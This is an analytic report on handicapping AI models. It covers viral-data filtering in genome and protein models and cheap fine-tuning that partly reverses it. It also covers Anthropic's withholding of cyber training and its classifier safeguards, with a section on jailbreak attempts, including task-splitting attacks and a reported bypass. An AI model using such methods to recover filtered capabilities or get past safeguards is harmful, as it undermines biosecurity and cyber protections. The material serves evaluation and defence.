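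Evo 2 is a genome model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners released in 2025. It learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its makers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

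According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the makers of the protein model ESM3 removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins when they trained the open version. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing viruses

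The filter weakened Evo 2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements and found an average correlation of 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured Evo 2's perplexity on 12 genomes of human-infecting viruses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median was 3.83, barely better than guessing.

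They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 other genomes of human-infecting viruses, keeping some details of the method private for safety. Perplexity on those 110 genomes fell to 2.16, though memorisation may explain some of the drop. On the 12 unseen genomes, it fell only to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference.

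Another test measured how well the models could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. No version of the model had been trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the model fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so an attacker would have gained nothing on this task by fine-tuning Evo 2.

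These results may understate what an attacker could recover. To save computing power, Black and colleagues cut the length of DNA the model could read at once from 1 million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model. They also tested only prediction, not whether the model could write viral sequences.

Wei and colleagues got a larger improvement. Their fine-tuning raised the correlation for mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. In tests of sequence prediction, the improvement carried over well to close relatives of the viruses used in fine-tuning, but poorly to more distant ones.

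Wei and colleagues also found signs of the missing knowledge without any fine-tuning. They fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations and a small set of laboratory results, and it predicted the effects of other mutations with a correlation of 0.159. They conclude that the model had picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter, but they describe the recovered ability as modest and not readily exploitable. Some of that score must come from the laboratory results themselves, because the same procedure reached about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that had not been trained on DNA sequences.

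Neither study could show how much the filter hindered an attacker, because neither had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. If that model would have scored 0.60 on the escape test, fine-tuning to 0.59 restored almost all the lost ability, but if it would have scored 0.80, most of the handicap remained. ESM-2 is a poor substitute because it has a different design and processes protein sequences instead of DNA.

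### ESM-2 with and without viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, supplied the comparison in October 2026. They trained 23 models from scratch on the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, one model learned from the full collection of about 50 million protein sequences and the others from filtered versions of it:

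| What the filter removed | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters. Every model had the same amount of training, so each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart that differed only in its training data.

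The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched their twins, and measured how much computation this took. The table shows results for the broadest filter. Costs assume that an H100, a specialised AI chip, rents for $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins from filtering | Computing cost to remove the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under $0.15 |
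| 35 million | 0.02 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | $47 to $79 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model. The costs in the table are for the group of viruses for which recovery took longest, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, recovery for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens cost only about $4 to $6.

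The handicap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viral proteins. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, had found the same pattern in text models.

The rising cost is less reassuring than it looks. Processing one token takes 4.1 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, which is enough to explain the increase between those two sizes. The estimated ranges for the number of tokens needed overlap, so the larger model may not have needed any more viral data. The highest estimate is about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the tokens processed in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but even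 a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000.

Ordinary scientific use can also weaken the handicap. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.091. The filtered model had therefore become better at predicting mutations in general, but it still lacked something that the unfiltered model had learned only from viral proteins.

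These figures come from one training run per model, and the runs were less than a third as long as those for the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably strengthen the filter's effect, because the gap on viral proteins was still growing when the runs ended.

### What the filter costs biologists

Filtering did almost no harm outside virology, so a laboratory that works on human enzymes or crop plants loses practically nothing by using the filtered variant. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and predictions about non-viral mutations improved with scale as much as they did without filtering. The two largest models trained without viral proteins were slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts at predicting which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch each other. By this measure, knowledge of viral proteins can be separated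 from knowledge of other proteins much more cleanly than medicine can be separated from biology in text models.

People who work on viruses often want the missing capability. Vaccine designers, for example, need to know which changes to a viral protein will preserve the shape that antibodies recognise, and Evo 2 is close to useless for that. Black and colleagues point out that this matters most in an epidemic, when vaccine designers have little time.

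Filtering can also make models less useful for gene therapy. Doctors often use disabled viruses, called vectors, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and some of the most widely used vectors come from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the damage that removing viral proteins did to the largest ESM-2 model's predictions. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so their performance there could fall the most. But filtering barely changed predictions about mutations in the influenza family. A filter that looks moderately effective on average may therefore greatly hinder gene-therapy researchers while doing little about some of the viruses that worry biosecurity experts.

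The main reason to accept these losses is that the models are released openly. The makers can't monitor or recall a model once its weights are public, so leaving out the data is one of the few precautions that apply to every copy. Vaccine researchers also have alternatives, such as the specialised tool that beat the fine-tuned Evo 2, and they can restore the missing skill themselves, since viral sequences are mostly public and the computing is cheap.

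That last argument undermines the filter, because an attacker can do the same unless they lack skills that a vaccine laboratory has. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that in practice filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so a lack of skill becomes less of a barrier each year.

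A narrower filter would leave the model more useful to researchers. At 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins almost two-thirds as much as the broadest filter did, though the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences. The damage was largely limited to the families removed, so a developer could keep the viruses that infect bacteria, for example.

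Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Withholding a virus family's sequences could work, because their models learned little about a missing family from the others. Withholding data is realistic for dangerous data that scientists have yet to produce, but nobody can withdraw the sequences already in public databases. Controlling access to the model would let a developer offer the unfiltered version to vetted vaccine laboratories and the filtered one to everyone else, but it would require a second training run.

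### Why text models may differ

Biological sequences are unusually easy to filter because databases record which organism each one came from. A developer can remove nearly all viral proteins by looking up that label. Text has no such labels, so in this respect the biological results are probably a best case for filtering.

Results from biological models probably make filtering look easier to undo than it would be in text models. Unlike material on weapons, viral sequences are public, well organised and already in the form the model learns from. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates. They calculate that the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, similar to their own figure, but only for someone who already had suitable text.

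The tests also measure different things. A protein model that predicts mutations well could help an expert, but it can't explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner or plan a project, which are the main worries with text models. No one knows how much a given rise in correlation increases the risk of an attack. Black and colleagues warn that average scores can mislead, because a model that is usually wrong might still occasionally produce a workable design.

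Most text models can also use information placed in the prompt, which ESM-2 was not built to do. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run. Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering may be less effective for these models, because the lookup can supply information that was filtered out of the training data, as a search tool can for a text model.

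## Claude Opus models held back in cybersecurity

Removing viral proteins barely affected what a protein model knew about other proteins. Hacking skill is much harder to isolate because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic tried to limit this skill in three models of its commercial Claude Opus series while improving their programming. Anthropic keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't retrain the models to test the handicap. The public evidence consists of benchmark scores, nearly all from Anthropic.

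### The experiment in Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting the release of its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the cybersecurity risks of such models. It planned to try new safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This means reducing them more than other capabilities, so that the model gets worse at hacking but not at ordinary programming.

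Anthropic has not explained how it did this. It could have filtered the training data, applied unlearning or left out security exercises. It did not use GRAM's removable modules, which no Claude model has. The announcement gives no figure for the reduction, and the word "experimented" makes it unclear whether the released model contains the result.

The best way to measure the reduction would be to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models. Anthropic has not published scores for such a version, so the closest comparison is with the previous model, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent, compared with 73.8 for Opus 4.6 and 83.1 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's release chart.

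The 0.7-point drop on CyberGym is too small to show anything by itself. The same chart has a 4.4-point drop on a test of web research, a skill that Anthropic didn't mention trying to reduce. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview isn't informative either, because Mythos Preview was more capable overall. The nearly unchanged CyberGym score is more suggestive, because the model became notably better at software engineering. If the two skills normally improve together, Opus 4.7 would have scored higher without the experiment. A reduction is therefore plausible, but the scores can't show whether it happened or how large it was.

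### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two models, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided training" both models on cyber tasks. After pretraining, developers improve a model by giving it many tasks and rewarding success, so leaving out hacking tasks at this stage deprives the model of practice at them.

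This is a much milder handicap than data filtering, because the pretraining data can still include writing about security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the technical report released with the model, describes training-data filtering only in general terms and does not mention removing writing about security. Anthropic also does not explain how it distinguished cyber tasks from programming tasks. Many ordinary programming exercises involve finding and fixing a bug, and some bugs are security flaws.

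Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, as not optimised for cybersecurity and attributes its skill in the subject to general capability. This is a weaker claim than the one about the Opus models, because a developer can fail to optimise for a skill without deliberately leaving it out.

Cyber skill still rose when the training was withheld. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card (2026), the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests when its safeguards were off. Opus 5 then improved much more over Opus 4.8.

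### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Finding a vulnerability is often only the first step. For example, a malformed web page might crash a browser, but it can take many more steps to turn that crash into control of the computer. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on both finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, without the classifiers that normally block such requests, and compared it with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time.

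OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, covers both stages. It uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and gives the model no hints about where the flaws might be. Causing a crash through a memory error scores 0.2. Gaining greater control over the program's memory scores more, and taking over what the program does next counts as a complete exploit and scores 1.0.

The Firefox test gives the model 50 groups of crashes that an older Claude model had already found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one of them into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Each model made 250 attempts, with half credit for controlling a register, a small store of data that the processor uses in calculations. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and several other defences, so a full score doesn't amount to a working attack on a Firefox user.

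ExploitBench also supplies the flaws, which are 41 recent ones in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It keeps several of that program's defences on and divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 measurable steps. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, tests planning instead. The model must carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with realistic software, monitoring that responds to intruders, and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

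| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

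The last column takes the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 and gives the part of it that Opus 5 made up. For full Firefox exploits, for example:

(52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 ÷ 79.6 ≈ 0.55

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 in the early stages of an attack but fell behind in the later ones. The gap was clearest on Firefox, where Mythos 5 reached at least half credit in 225 attempts and finished the exploit in 221 of them (98 per cent). Opus 5 reached that level in 218 attempts but finished only 131 (60 per cent). Opus 4.8 finished about 13 per cent.

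In the Firefox test, the model is given the crashes, so the result is weak evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities, though Anthropic reads it as a further sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at this. The main evidence for similar skill is therefore OSS-Fuzz, where both models may have reached the limit of what the test can measure. If about a fifth of the targets have no vulnerability that any current model can find, two models of different skill could both score 80 per cent.

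The difference in complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, 4 against 13, is also weaker evidence than it seems because the counts are so small. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20. The Firefox difference, 131 against 221 out of 250, is far too large to be due to chance.

In a fifth test, ExploitGym, models write exploits for 869 real vulnerabilities in open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux operating system. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when the models had two hours for each vulnerability, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when they had six.

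### The British test networks

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent tries to get from a given starting point to a goal such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Anthropic reproduced the institute's findings word for word in the Opus 5 system card.

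On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable with both Mythos models. "Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, although it averaged fewer steps. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have solved it.

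These results are compatible with Anthropic's because attacking the networks takes different skills. The institute builds its ranges with weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a file can log in to the next machine without writing a browser exploit. It needs to search thoroughly, keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends, much as a programmer does on a long job.

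CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, since it also consists of long attacks on networks and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead. An important difference is that Irregular's networks include monitoring that responds to the intruder, while the institute's only record detections, so being detected doesn't hinder a careless attacker. The difference in results may also be partly luck, since Mythos 5's lead of 13.3 percentage points equals only 1.2 of the nine challenges.

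The ranges are also poor at separating two models of similar skill. A model that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. "The Last Ones" is almost too easy for the best models and the other two ranges are still too hard, so two models could get similar results even if one is more capable.

How much the handicap limits an attacker depends on the target. The institute judged that Opus 5, once it had a foothold in the network, could attack a small company with weak security about as well as the Mythos models could. If the classifiers failed, Anthropic's decision to withhold cyber training would therefore do little to protect such a company. It would do more to protect a heavily defended program such as a browser, because attacking one requires the kind of exploit that Opus 5 often failed to finish.

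### Why exploit-writing lagged

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presented the gap as a deliberate result of avoiding cyber training. This is plausible because ordinary programming gives a model plenty of practice in reading code and noticing mistakes, so it should learn to find vulnerabilities even without cyber training. But few programmers ever need to turn a memory error into control of a machine, so a model trained only on ordinary programming would have little practice at it.

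But the comparison with Mythos 5 doesn't isolate the effect of cyber training. The two models differ in other ways, and the system card's cybersecurity chapter doesn't describe what cyber training, if any, Mythos 5 received. If Mythos 5 also received none, something else must explain its lead.

A difference in size might explain the gap. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, which suggests that it is smaller. A larger model might be better at a long, intricate job like writing an exploit, regardless of its training. This is consistent with the ExploitGym results, where the gap opened up when the models had more time. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is also better at long, independent research projects in biology, and it hasn't reported leaving biology out of Opus 5's training.

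The main evidence against size as the full explanation is that Opus 5 beat every other model, including Fable 5, on some tests of programming and office work. If size explained everything, Opus 5 should also have trailed on difficult programming jobs, but it led on several. Size and the removal of the cyber tasks probably both contributed, and only testing a version of Opus 5 with those tasks put back would show how much each one mattered.

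The gap might also exist because Opus 5 sometimes stopped early when it could have gone on, since switching off the classifiers doesn't undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's second run of ExploitBench provides a partial check, because an automatic message told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 steps to 10.14, while Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 with the same message. Giving up early therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall in the first run.

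Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 gives firmer evidence about the handicap, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. Opus 5, released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, achieved some score on twice the share of OSS-Fuzz targets and produced full Firefox exploits at almost six times the rate. Its full exploits on ExploitBench numbered 99, up from 2. Anthropic attributes these gains to general improvement. If that is right, exploit-writing also improves with general ability, though it is less closely tied to it than bug-finding is, and withholding the training delays the skill without preventing it.

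It is unknown how easily someone could bring out the rest of the skill. A determined attacker would build special software around the model to improve its performance, but Anthropic did not do this to raise its ExploitBench score. Anthropic has also not reported how much fine-tuning on exploit-writing Opus 5 would need to match Mythos 5. The amount could be small, because a model that knows the theory and programs well may need only a little practice. Greenblatt and colleagues restored most of a hidden programming skill with one good demonstration, although their models had learned that skill before the researchers hid it.

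### What customers got in return

Anthropic put lighter filtering on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, and expected the cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often. It also let every customer use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 still blocks searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, writing exploits, and penetration testing (trial attacks on a system with its owner's permission). Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some of these blocks removed.

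The rule treats source code and compiled programs differently because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Thezvi noticed that the rule favours companies that publish only compiled programs. Outsiders can't use Opus 5 to look for flaws in those programs, even if they are independent researchers who would report what they found.

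Anthropic's own applications send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 by default. Opus 4.8 is a fairly safe model for these requests because it produced only 2 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 99 for Opus 5. An older variant with a stronger handicap thus remains useful after the same treatment is no longer enough for its successor.

The handicap may not explain much of the lighter filtering that customers get. Anthropic says in the system card that Opus 5 needed safeguards like those on Fable 5 because it sometimes approached Mythos 5's abilities, and Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's do. Much of the reduction in filtering seems to come from allowing work on source code and from fewer false alarms on defensive tasks, such as repairing a known flaw. A developer could make both changes without handicapping the model.

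On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. It had the strongest cyber skills of any model Anthropic had released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5.1 also lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Handicapping Opus 5 may therefore have saved its customers some interruptions, but it wasn't necessary to give the public access to bug-finding.

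### Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

The gap between the Opus and Mythos models closed in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 had substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*, reports CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6 per cent for Opus 5.5, 61.7 for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0 for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7 per cent in July, so the test conditions had presumably changed, and the September scores are comparable only with one another.

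Sonnet 5.5 followed within a week. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, reports that the model has cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 5 but costs $2 per million input tokens instead of $5. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, managed no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3 per cent of the CyScenarioBench challenges in July. Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model with the kind of cyber restrictions that Anthropic had reserved for its most capable models, and riskier requests go to Sonnet 5 instead.

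It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld cyber training from either model. Anthropic (2026) published summaries of both on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. The summaries describe the models' training in general terms and don't mention the policy, but they are short, so the omission is only slight evidence that Anthropic dropped the policy.

If Anthropic continued to withhold the training, general improvement was enough to bring Opus 5.5 level with a model that had been far ahead of Opus 5. If it stopped withholding it, it did so after two or three models, perhaps because customers wanted better security work or because the handicap was achieving too little. Either way, a developer that wants a model to be strong at programming but weak at hacking would have to remove something from the model, and Anthropic has not shown that it can do this without making the model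 worse at programming.

Opus 5.5 relies on its classifiers instead. They enforce the same rules as Opus 5's classifiers, but Anthropic temporarily set them to block more borderline requests as a safety margin against jailbreaks. Many cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The model's own refusals are less reliable than before. In a test of 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 per cent without the extra safeguards, compared with 88.5 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

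## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model released in two forms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers around the model stop it from doing advanced work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those classifiers, and only vetted organisations can use it. With the Opus models, Anthropic had tried to limit hacking skill during training. Fable 5 has the full skill in its weights, so its handicap depends almost entirely on systems outside the model.

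The design let Anthropic sell a kind of model it had considered too dangerous for general release. In April, it had given Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from considering existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. At launch, Anthropic charged the same for both forms, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output, which was under half of what Mythos Preview cost.

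Like GRAM's removable modules, the classifiers allow several variants to come from one training run. But they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, so anyone who stole the weights would get the unrestricted version. Anthropic wrote in the pair's system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology skills by stealing the weights.

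### How Fable 5 handles a request

A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic. It is a simple classifier that detects a subject from the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a request. If a user asks for code to exploit a flaw in a company's file server and the probe flags the request, the conversation goes to a second classifier, a separate language model. The system combines the two classifiers' outputs to decide whether to block the conversation. This presumably saves money, since the model has to compute its activations anyway and the more expensive classifier runs only on what the probe flags.

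To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated systems built to defeat the classifiers. It put most weight on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

When a request is blocked, the response depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice with that model's name. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a coded reason by default, but can choose an automatic fallback to another model. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse to write the exploit. Anthropic recommended that security professionals use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program.

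With a fallback, the strength of the handicap depends on the model that takes over. Fable 5's results on Anthropic's cyber tests were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which rarely completes an exploit. After Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic began sending biology requests to it but kept sending cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Opus 5 at writing exploits.

Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which could give a competitor a similar model without safeguards. The system card adds a fourth area, frontier AI development, which Anthropic left out of its launch post.

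Anthropic made the restrictions especially broad in biology. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. But in one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein language models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use this virus, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but it was much less sure of this than with earlier models.

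Because the classifiers for each subject work separately, Anthropic could plan a third form for life scientists. The launch plans gave these capability profiles:

| Form | Users | Advanced cybersecurity | Advanced biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Allowed | Blocked |
| Planned biology form | A small number of life scientists | Blocked | Allowed |

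### Attempts to get past the classifiers

The classifiers caught nearly all attempts at cyber work when nobody tried to evade them. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's cyber tests when the system was set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The delay suggests that they often respond to a developing pattern of work rather than a single suspicious word. 10a Labs, one of the firms that tested the safeguards, also found that they detected the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together.

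A determined attacker would try to disguise that pattern. Several groups attacked the safeguards before the launch, but many of them worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar classifiers rather than on Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
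| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |

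Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Anthropic highlighted this result in its launch post, citing over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing. But those hours were spent in the public competition, where people attacked Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated the hours from roughly 100,000 attempts, which works out at an average of 36 seconds each, so many of the attempts can't have been very elaborate. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could do.

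Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and start again, which let it break a task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.8, both under their normal safeguards, and 5 per cent with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were stricter, but the tasks were short and mostly simple, and Anthropic itself designed the attacker.

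The strongest evidence against the safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still improving their method when Fable 5 launched. The institute cautioned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks as they went.

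Trajectory Labs' exploit also shows that a skilled team could get a serious result without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them whenever someone published a universal jailbreak. The test results are roughly consistent with that expectation.

A safeguard that only slows attackers down is useful if someone notices the attack in the meantime. Anthropic therefore began storing all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers. This lets its staff look for attacks spread across many requests that may each look harmless. It is also a drawback for companies that do not want a supplier to store their data.

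### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

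Export controls restrict who can receive a technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in their use to keep foreign nationals from frontier AI models. The firm advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially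 to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing that other models lacked. It later tested this claim and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

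These comparisons are persuasive evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what the technique could have obtained, since a method that works on simple flaws might also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

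Anthropic's later policy supports its view of the risk, because the June bypass mainly unlocked a use that Anthropic came to consider acceptable for the public within three months. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. It still does not let them write exploits.

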